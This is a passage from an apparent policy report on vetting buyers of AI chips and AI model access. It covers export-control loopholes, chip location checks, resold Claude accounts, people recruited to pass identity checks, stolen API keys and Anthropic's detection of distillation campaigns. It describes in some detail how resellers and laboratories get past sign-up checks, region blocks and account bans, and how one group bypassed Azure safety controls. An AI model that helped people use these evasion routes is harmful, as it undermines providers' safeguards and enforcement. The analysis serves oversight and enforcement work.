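
Checking names against a list fails if the buyer uses a new name. A company on the Entity List can set up or buy another firm that isn't listed. BIS then has to notice that firm, connect it to the listed company and add it to the list, and the goods may ship in the meantime.

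The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, suggests how long enforcement can take. The United States has blacklisted the company and its affiliates after claims that it helped divert Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). The claims are unproven. Megaspeed says it is investigating and that the businesswoman at the centre of the claims left in August 2025, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026). The listing came after the suspected shipments, so it can only affect future ones.

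Lists do have some force against the companies on them, because sellers risk heavy fines. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, for exports to a listed company. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million in 2025. Both are large American firms that could easily have looked up a customer's name, so the cases also show that sellers don't always comply with a list.

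In September 2025, BIS tried to close the gap with a rule known as the affiliates rule or the 50 percent rule. It extends the restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they own at least half, even if those firms are not listed themselves. Until then, BIS had generally treated an unlisted subsidiary as a separate company. The change moves work from the government to the seller, who has to find out who owns a buyer as well as its name.

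The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its Affiliates Rule in November 2025, about six weeks after publishing it. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs it to 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. When a government uses a vetting rule as a bargaining chip, it may suspend or restore the rule for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

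Even if it were in force, the rule would stop only some evasion. A listed company could keep its stake in a new firm at 49 percent, or ask a friendly businessman to own the firm on paper. The rule also depends on sellers being able to discover owners, which banks have found difficult even with lower thresholds and more experience. It would probably work best against the simplest form of evasion, where a listed group orders through a subsidiary that appears in its own annual report. That could still help considerably, since replacing open subsidiaries with hidden ones costs money and involves more people who might talk. Some AI companies have written their own ownership rules, which do not depend on the trade talks.

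### Customers who rent computing power

A company that cannot import advanced chips may be able to rent time on chips in another country. A rule about shipments does not obviously apply, because no goods cross the border to the customer. The data centre or cloud company is then the supplier that needs to know its customer.

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government agree with industry on a threshold of computing power, high enough to exempt most customers and low enough to capture anyone building the most advanced models. Compute providers would identify the customers above it, keep records and report high-risk ones. Egan and Heim argued that renting offers finer control than selling, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can switch off a chip after it ships. The scheme has not been put into effect.

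In January 2024, BIS proposed a similar rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The reporting duty rested on a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the rule appears never to have become final.

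The Remote Access Security Act would take a more direct approach by giving BIS the power to regulate remote access to advanced computing when that access creates risks for national security or foreign policy. Congress was still considering the bill in July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

BIS then acted without waiting for the bill. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 controls data-centre chips according to who will use them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold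 is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the work among connected sites.

The rule can also apply to a data centre that took delivery of chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

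In practice, a data centre now has to know where its large customers' ultimate owners are based. This ownership check is much like the one in the suspended affiliates rule, but it looks at the owner's country instead of a list of names. It catches a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group if records show the link, but misses a front company whose registered owner is a local resident, unless someone in the supply chain knows who is behind it. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and exempts buyers that have US headquarters or a US parent. BIS has in effect decided that ordinary vetting can't separate honest buyers from dishonest ones in those countries, so it wants to review each transaction. That is less drastic than a bank closing the accounts of a whole category of clients, but an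 honest Malaysian firm still has to apply for a licence to buy chips that it could once buy without one.

Auditors could check such limits by adding up how much computing each customer used. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer who runs 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at half capacity for 30 days performs about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 2023 order set its reporting threshold for AI models at 10²⁶ operations, about 77 times as many. A customer can split work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald think providers would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They also concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need unusually large amounts of computing.

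### Checking the buyer or tracking the chip

Avellar and Grunewald compare customer vetting with methods of looking for the chips themselves. They rate each method by how reliably it would detect violations by state-linked organisations, companies that buy through intermediaries, and firms that exist mainly to broker illegal sales. All of them would find a high-rated method difficult to evade. A sophisticated organisation could evade a medium-rated method, and an organisation with moderate resources could evade a low-rated one.

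| Method | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Miss owners who are absent from the data |
| Independent audits of those checks | Medium | Rely on sellers to report the right customers |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | A front company can have a suitable business |
| Tracing export documents | Low | Buyers can forge papers |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Staged scenes or synthetic video |
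| On-site inspection | High | Expensive and slow |
| Recalling chips at random | High | Needs a register of owners and trained staff |
| Measuring a chip's response time | High | Works only once a chip is running and online |

Enhanced customer checks go further than the usual collection of company documents. For high-risk sales, the seller would collect the names of parent companies, beneficial owners, directors and major shareholders, along with the addresses where the chips will run. It would screen them against the official lists, probably with commercial software that searches company records, and certify the result to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as medium because it depends on the software's data, which may be out of date or miss an owner hidden behind several layers of companies. The checks also work only before the sale, so they cannot show where the chips are once they have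 left the seller.

The paper's ratings are all judgements, not test results, and the one for on-site inspection looks generous, since the paper describes how the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly staged an inspection. An inspection probably deserves a high rating if the inspector chooses machines at random, switches them on and checks that each is the right one. If the inspector only looks at boxes, the rating seems closer to medium, or even low. This kind of rating also leaves out a weakness that the Inspector General's audits point to, that an agency may not make the visit or may ignore the result.

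Random recall would have been harder to stage. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If the owner has sold a share *f* of its chips, and BIS recalls *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one of the recalled chips is missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a tenth of the chips gone, ten requests would expose the owner about 65 percent of the time and 30 requests about 96 percent of the time. If nearly all the chips have gone to China, as prosecutors allege of many of Company-1's servers, one request would probably be enough. The burden on an honest owner would be modest. A study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year, so data centres already have routines for swapping them. An owner could still try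 to return a different chip with a copied serial number, so embassy staff would have to be able to recognise a substitute.

A trusted server can check roughly how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message. Advanced chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity when they reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply is easy but only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look closer is harder, although a better network route can shorten the delay somewhat, and someone who took over the trusted server could falsify the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia is developing a version for its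 own chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

These methods rate higher than customer checks because they depend less on what the buyer says. A false lease or a respectable director does not change a chip's distance from a server in Singapore. An AI company that hosts its own model is already better placed than a chip exporter. The model stays on the company's machines and every request passes through them, although a request does not prove who wrote it.

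Response times cannot locate chips that are boxed up on a ship or in a warehouse, where Company-1's servers allegedly changed hands. A missing response could still be informative if BIS expected every exported chip to report within some period. Company-1 would then have had to explain why servers worth $2.5 billion had never come online in Southeast Asia.

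## Resold AI accounts, borrowed identities and front companies

An AI company cannot tell who wrote a request, so resellers can sell access to Claude and other American models to people who live where the company doesn't operate, would fail its checks, or want to pay less.

### Account suppliers, resellers and buyers

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, is the fullest description of the trade. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so developers there buy it from resellers they call "transfer stations". A reseller's server abroad sends the customer's requests to Claude through one of the reseller's own accounts and passes back the answers.

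Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole supply chain, which is split among three trades whose members mostly never deal with one another directly. Account suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, using foreign phone numbers, payment cards and, where necessary, a person to pass the identity check, all provided by specialists. Resellers spread their customers' requests across these accounts and try to rotate accounts before the provider flags them. The buyers are individual programmers, companies, developers who build the model into their own products, and smaller resellers who sell it on to the public.

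When the provider bans a reseller's accounts, the suppliers and buyers remain, and Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours. A misuser also doesn't need to find a willing stranger with a passport, because a supplier has already done so and spread the cost over many customers. Vetting was supposed to deter casual opportunists, who would never buy a false identity, but some of them may pay for resold access.

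Most buyers of resold accounts are probably not dangerous. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts for distillation. Qian argues that the memo confuses a few laboratories with a much larger market of students, professors, hobbyists and software developers who want a better tool. If so, a reseller's accounts carry mostly harmless requests, and a provider would struggle to identify a customer who wants help with a weapon.

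Qian's evidence is strongest on prices and how the trade is organised, because sellers advertise openly and buyers rank them by price and reliability. Her profiles of the participants come from informal conversations, and her report that agents travel to Africa and Latin America to recruit people for identity checks is based on similar conversations and desk research. She could not verify how many accounts depend on stolen cards, or whether resellers systematically sell records of their customers' requests.

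She also doesn't estimate how many people use resellers. One hint is that Singapore, which has fewer people than New York City, led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Chinese users connecting through Singapore could explain this, but so could the city's wealth and large technology industry.

### Why access can cost a tenth of the official price

Qian reports a usual price of one yuan, or about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of use, and some sellers charge only 10 percent or even 5 percent of the official rate. Much of the discount has nothing to do with vetting, so these low prices don't necessarily mean that getting past vetting costs sellers almost nothing.

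Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists several of the same sources of cheap access as Qian. They may not be fully independent, because Lenhard relied mainly on one Chinese-language forum thread and Qian also drew on public discussions. The table combines the two accounts.

| Source of the discount | Who bears the cost | What it suggests about vetting |
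|---|---|---|
| Several users share one flat-rate subscription | Provider | Little, since one genuine subscriber is enough |
| Free credits collected through many new accounts | Provider | Sign-up checks are cheap to pass repeatedly |
| Unused quotas, and company or student discounts | Provider | Little, since the account holder may be genuine |
| Stolen cards and reversed payments | Cardholder, bank or provider | Payment checks are weak |
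| Requests sent through another company's unprotected chatbot | That company | Nothing, since the company is a genuine customer |
| Sale of users' requests and answers | User | Nothing |
| A weaker model sold under a better one's name | User | Nothing, since the request may never reach the provider |

Shared subscriptions alone could explain a very low price. Qian says that resellers divide a $200 monthly plan among several users, because the same amount of use would cost far more at pay-per-use rates. If the plan allowed $2,000 worth of use (an invented figure), a reseller would break even at 10 cents per dollar of use. A $30 identity for the account would raise the break-even price to only 11.5 cents, and a $300 identity would raise it to 25 cents.

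Quick bans would hurt the reseller much more. If the provider closes the account after three days without a refund, the reseller has paid $230 for about $200 worth of use, or $1.15 per dollar of use, more than the official price. A price of 10 cents therefore suggests that accounts last a fairly long time or that the reseller has other income. Some Chinese developers have said publicly that resellers do have other income, and that they use low prices to attract customers whose records they can sell.

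To judge a check by its effect on resale prices, a researcher would need to know what the same sellers charged for the same model before and after the check began, and to confirm that buyers really got that model. Neither Qian nor Willison gives such figures. A provider could collect them by buying resold access. It could also search its logs for its test requests to find the accounts the reseller was using.

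### What buyers of resold access received

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether resellers deliver the models they advertise. They started with the 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. Among the 92 projects that used commercial models through an API, 21 sent requests to a reseller. They then searched public code for the same server addresses, followed any new ones, and identified 17 services used in 187 academic papers.

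Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services closed before the researchers wrote up their results. A buyer who avoids an AI company's identity check may therefore be giving money and private data to a stranger.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three of the services, which they chose partly for their popularity. They compared eight models on each service with the same models on the official service, using mathematics and science questions. They also tested three of the models on medical and legal questions, and averaged the results over three rounds. The biggest gap was on a set of medical exam questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official service but about 37 percent through the resellers.

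A service can score worse without having swapped the model, so the researchers also tried to identify each model from its answers to a set of probing questions. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model, the answers looked more like those of a different model. In tests on models whose identity they knew, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services and missed 5 percent of substitutions, so false flags would account for about one of the 11 at most. One service charged the full official price for OpenAI's GPT-5, but its answers resembled those of a small, freely downloadable Chinese model. Some of the other mismatches were between versions from the same developer.

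The resellers probably used the real model for the medical questions. On all three services, answers to the probing questions matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers suspect that the resellers limited how much the model could reason before answering, to save money. Qian cites the medical scores as evidence that resellers swapped models and says the researchers audited 17 services, but they identified 17 and tested only three.

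One reseller charged about seven times the official price for a model. Across the 24 combinations, the researchers found no link between price and loss of accuracy, though with so few they could easily have missed a modest one. Buyers clearly can't rely on price as a guide to accuracy.

Resold access could also be less useful to someone trying to misuse a model. In one test with disguised harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers. But one reseller's version of another model scored higher than the official one. If a reseller passes a request to a different model, the result doesn't show whether the original provider's vetting and monitoring work. The researchers could not see how the services got their accounts, so their tests don't show which checks the accounts had passed.

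### What changed after each new rule

The basic barriers for Chinese users are the requirements for a foreign phone number and a foreign payment card with a matching billing address, and a block on connections from unsupported regions. Specialist suppliers emerged to help users get past each one. The Cambridge researchers found that text-message verifications cost from a few cents to a few dollars, which suggests that the phone check adds little to the cost of an account. Of 92 research projects, 21 used a reseller, which shows that supply was plentiful under these rules, at least for academics. That is a single count of papers from 2024, so it shows no trend, and there are no comparable figures for how long accounts lasted.

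In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies themselves operate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), Anthropic was the first American AI company to limit sales in this way, and an executive said the aim was to curb Beijing's military and intelligence use of its technology. The rule resembles the US government's affiliates rule for exports, published the same month, but unlike that rule it has stayed in force.

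The rule presumably closed some accounts, but Anthropic hasn't said how many. It may also have sent new customers to resellers, because a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that had bought Claude openly now had to stop using it or hide its ownership. Nobody has published resellers' prices from before and after the change.

The identity check followed in April 2026. The next month, Qian reported that resold access was still available at a tenth of the official price, so the check had not obviously made it expensive. But she gives no prices from before April, and resellers could have kept prices steady by delivering a worse service. The check also covers only some users. Qian was still using Claude from mainland China through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and nobody had asked her for ID.

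In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that large Chinese companies still had access to Claude, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. The payments company Ant gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which created TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks. Other firms had foreign subsidiaries buy access through cloud platforms such as Microsoft Azure. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law.

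Better identity verification would have done little about any of these cases:

- Ant's Singapore entity is a real company with a well-known parent. Anthropic needed to ask who owned it, and a search of company records might have been enough.
- ByteDance's engineers were real people with their own documents. An identity check shows who an engineer is, but not who pays for the subscription or benefits from the work.
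- A cloud platform signs up its own customers, so Anthropic depends on the platform to find out who owns them and to act on the answer.

None of these companies seems to have needed a front company, since an openly owned subsidiary or an employee's own account was enough. If Anthropic blocks both methods, a determined company could still set up a front company, though that would be slower and riskier than reimbursing an employee's subscription.

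Anthropic told the Financial Times that it constantly updates its detection and works with partners to ban accounts. It reportedly looks at signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and also targets resellers. It said it was the only leading AI developer to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control, including their subsidiaries abroad. If that is correct, a subsidiary that loses Claude may be able to buy a rival American model openly, which limits what the rule can achieve alone. The Financial Times report shows that the ownership rule had not ended access after ten months, but not how much the rule had reduced access.

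Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that from 12 November Anthropic would block organisations under Russian control from its app, API and models on cloud platforms. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule had existed since the previous year, although Russian media treated it as new. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes that took effect that day as clarifications. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. If the number of Russian or Chinese accounts fell after 12 November, tougher enforcement or publicity would be a likelier cause than a new prohibition.

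EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that one user passed a check on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and lost the account. Another said that a review had accepted a Chinese passport but that Anthropic later revoked access. Others passed with Chinese passports and kept their accounts. These reports can't show what usually happens, because people who lose an account are more likely to post about it, and by 12 November Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures. They suggest, however, that Anthropic sometimes reviews customers again after they have passed. A second review could be worse for resellers than a stricter first one, because their costs depend so much on how long an account lasts.

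From 20 November 2026, OpenAI screens outside services that give their users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Unauthorised resellers are unlikely to apply, but the requirement could make them easier to remove. OpenAI would only have to show that an account was passing on other people's requests without approval, not that anyone had misused the model. It is too early to say whether the requirement has affected the supply or price of resold access.

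### People who lend their identities

A live selfie matched to a physical document is hard to fake, so suppliers have a reason to recruit real people. Qian described such recruitment in May, and more specific reports came from Indonesia in November. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) relays a story from the Indonesian news site Tirto.id about a viral post on a Chinese social network. The post's writer claimed he had ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers there cash to take an identity check in person, so he could resell the Claude accounts.

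The claim may be a boast. Somewhat better evidence comes from the Hong Kong news site HK01, which found advertisements for accounts in the names of Indonesians, priced from 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340) depending on the subscription plan. The advertisements show that sellers thought they could find buyers, but Antipov found no independent confirmation of completed sales linked to the viral post. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), an Indonesian blog post, notes that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed the stories.

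The advertised prices are unconfirmed, but they roughly indicate what a buyer pays for a verified identity. The cheapest accounts were advertised at about $50 for everything, so the identity can't cost more than that. If the most expensive account included a month of the $200 plan, the seller was asking about $140 for the rest. These figures are close enough to the $30 assumed for hiring someone to pass a check that the earlier estimates of evasion costs still seem reasonable.

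The sellers may have expected Anthropic to close many of the accounts. They gave no guarantee against later bans, so the buyer carries that risk. The risk matters little to someone with only a few dangerous questions, but a company that wanted to use Claude all year might have to keep buying new accounts.

Similar reports from Russia rest on weaker evidence. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), a Russian tabloid article, repeats a Telegram channel's claim that sellers verify Claude accounts with documents from citizens of other former Soviet countries.

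Other sellers offer AI-generated documents, but users of Chinese-language forums complain about the quality. Persona, the firm that runs Anthropic's identity checks, analysed more than 27 million selfies from many industries that it rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. According to Antipov, 76.5 percent of the attempts did not involve AI-generated images. The figures cover only the fakes that Persona caught, so they don't measure how many succeeded. They also leave out recruited villagers, whose faces and documents are genuine. In September Persona introduced a way to re-examine suspicious checks after they are complete, but it is not known whether Anthropic uses it or how well it detects recruits.

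People who lend their faces take risks they may not understand. Qian warns that a supplier could reuse their images to open bank accounts for fraud, invent employment records or make fake videos, and that the person pictured could face the legal consequences. They may also lose access themselves, for instance because OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation.

Qian presents these harms as possible and does not document any victims. The Indonesian blog discusses a second unconfirmed story, which gives a hint of how recruiters might treat people. A share-trading app offered new users free shares worth 100,000 rupiah, about $6. According to the story, people went to poor villages, signed up the residents, sold the shares and gave the villagers rice.

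Resold access also exposes its buyers, because every request passes through the reseller's server, along with any private code or personal details in it. Some Chinese developers warn that leaked records could be used for fraud or even blackmail. A misuser hiding from an AI company would therefore leave a full record with the reseller, although the AI company and the police in its country may never be able to get it.

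### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

Sometimes the vetted customer is the victim. A company's software identifies itself to an AI provider with an access key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. A thief who copies the key gets the company's verified status and its access to restricted models, and the company gets the bill. Even a perfect check at sign-up would not prevent this, because the provider can't repeat the identity check each time the software sends a request.

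In a civil complaint that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer keys to reach AI services on its Azure cloud. Microsoft said the group collected credentials customers had exposed online, bypassed safety controls and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

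These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but they show how little customer records help after a theft. Microsoft's files would have identified the companies that owned the keys, not the people using them. The group both obtained access and resold it, two trades that Qian describes separately.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. It said the attacks cost little because attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The centre did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. If most use open models, which they can download, closing every reseller would make little difference to them.

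AI also makes keys easier to steal. According to the centre, attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They could then use stolen keys to run more attacks and find more keys, though nobody has measured whether this is happening on a large scale.

Willison worries about a related kind of theft that does not require a key. Many companies put a chatbot on their website and pay an AI provider for every answer. If the chatbot will answer any question, a reseller can send its own customers' requests through it at the company's expense. Willison wants providers to let companies set a strict spending limit on each key, so that an application stops working when it reaches the limit. This would not stop the theft, but it would cap the bill and make stolen keys less valuable to resellers. Monitoring is easier in these cases than with a new customer,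 because the provider already knows how the account normally behaves and can look for a sudden change.

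## What usage monitoring finds after customers are admitted

An AI company can notice a stolen key because the account's usage changes. Someone who opens new accounts for misuse has no earlier usage to compare against, so the company has to judge the accounts by the content and volume of their requests and by what the accounts have in common.

### Content, volume and links between accounts

The content of a request is the most direct evidence of misuse. If a customer asks for help breaking into a named hospital's network, software can block the request before the model answers. But much misuse looks more innocent. Anthropic describes a typical distillation prompt that an honest analyst could also have written, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning.

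Volume and repetition can reveal such a prompt. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to compare each customer's usage with their subscription, and to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. CyberInsider, a security news site, lists more signs from the same advisory, such as automated activity around the clock and one account used from many internet addresses.

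Resellers tend to produce these signs because they expect bans and want to get full value from each account first. They can hide the signs, but doing so raises their costs. If an account lasts 20 days and the reseller increases its use evenly over the first ten to look like an ordinary customer, the reseller gets 15 days' worth of full use instead of 20. It then spends a third more on accounts for the same number of exchanges.

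Links between accounts matter most when someone spreads misuse across many of them. If 500 accounts share 50,000 variations of the data-analyst prompt, each sends only 100, which is normal for a working analyst. If the company notices that the accounts pay with the same cards, start and stop at the same times or connect through the same servers, it can add up their requests as if they came from one customer.

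### Three distillation campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running the campaigns that produced over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns differed greatly in size:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted | Evidence that identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
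| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewritten political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of software tools | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

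Metadata is the information that accompanies a request apart from its text, such as the time and the network address.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its accounts stood out when viewed together because they sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was spreading the load across accounts, partly to avoid detection. However, managing the accounts as a group made them resemble one another.

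The content of DeepSeek's requests also stood out. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would give DeepSeek worked examples for training a model to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A laboratory can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. In other requests, DeepSeek asked for harmless rewrites of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Many honest software companies have one model grade another's work, but few would want the political rewrites in bulk.

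Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic says there were hundreds of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000, each handled more than 3,400 exchanges on average, at least five times the average for the three campaigns together. At that rate, a $30 replacement account would have added less than a cent to the cost of each exchange. Anthropic doesn't say how long the accounts lasted, but these figures suggest that it stopped Moonshot's accounts much more slowly than those in the other two campaigns.

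Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Honest customers also try new models, but they usually test one before moving half their work to it. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the US agencies took the speed of the switch as evidence that MiniMax was watching for releases and had its systems ready.

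Anthropic doesn't say whether it had identified MiniMax before the switch. If it had, it must have left at least some accounts open. Leaving accounts open helps a company learn who is behind a campaign, but it lets the laboratory keep collecting answers.

Anthropic compared IP addresses, metadata and infrastructure to decide who was responsible, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It says it has high confidence in its conclusions. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check whether an account belonged to a particular researcher. Anthropic also competes with the three laboratories, and it used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

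*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security opinion article in favour of sanctions, summarises several similar accusations by other American companies. Microsoft's researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models and hidden the traffic behind other companies' routing services. Google reported an increase in attempts over the previous year, and Lawfare, a site on law and national security, mentions one that sent 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini model. These reports make a mistaken accusation less likely, though all come from American companies with similar interests.

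The laboratories reached Claude through resellers. Anthropic describes networks that spread requests across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so that closing one account or route leaves the rest working. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say which laboratories used this network, or how many of the network's accounts are among the 24,000.

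Anthropic's account doesn't mention any passport or selfie helping to expose the campaigns. The evidence of shared payment methods came from customer records, but the names came from metadata. Anthropic began asking some users for photo ID only two months later, so the campaigns provide no evidence of how well that check works.

Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. Customers on these routes get special treatment because of a status they claim, and a live selfie would not prove that someone's start-up exists. Anthropic learned from monitoring which of its checks on such claims were weak, and it could hardly have learned this from the sign-up forms.

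The tighter checks apparently did not keep Moonshot out for long. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that in June 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, which was still Anthropic's most advanced commercially available model in September. The accusation came four months after Anthropic publicly named Moonshot and matched accounts to its senior staff.

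### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued official accusations against the three laboratories in Anthropic's account and against Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had collected billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

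The agencies recommend three immediate actions, none of which is an identity check. AI companies should detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models. SecureWorld reports that the agencies also advise general protections such as rate limits and access controls. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) calls for stronger account verification to expose fraudulent registrations, but that is the trade publication's own suggestion.

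This emphasis makes sense given the evasion the agencies describe. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Others went through resellers or through services that strip out information about the user. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. A document check at one provider would have affected only some of these routes, and a company's own developers could have passed it.

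The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. A provider might reduce how deeply the model reasons, change its style, or show a different but still correct line of reasoning. It would not tell the suspect, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. The agencies want legitimate safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told. CyberInsider reports that the agencies reserve the measure for high-confidence cases, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that each false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way of knowing.

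Secrecy would also make the provider's mistakes harder to count. Anthropic found 1,700 wrongful bans in the second half of 2025 because people who lose an account can appeal, but someone who receives slightly worse answers has no ban to appeal. Distillers may be better able than these customers to notice the worse answers, since the agencies say distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

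The advisory is more specific about which models each company used than about the evidence for it. Some of it overlaps with Anthropic's account, including the 24-hour switch and the networks with tens of thousands of accounts, so it does not independently confirm those points. At least one passage has inconsistent dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the campaign lasted longer than they say.

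Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. No account check or monitoring system could have stopped Moonshot from using that model, and Moonshot would not have needed a reseller to get it.

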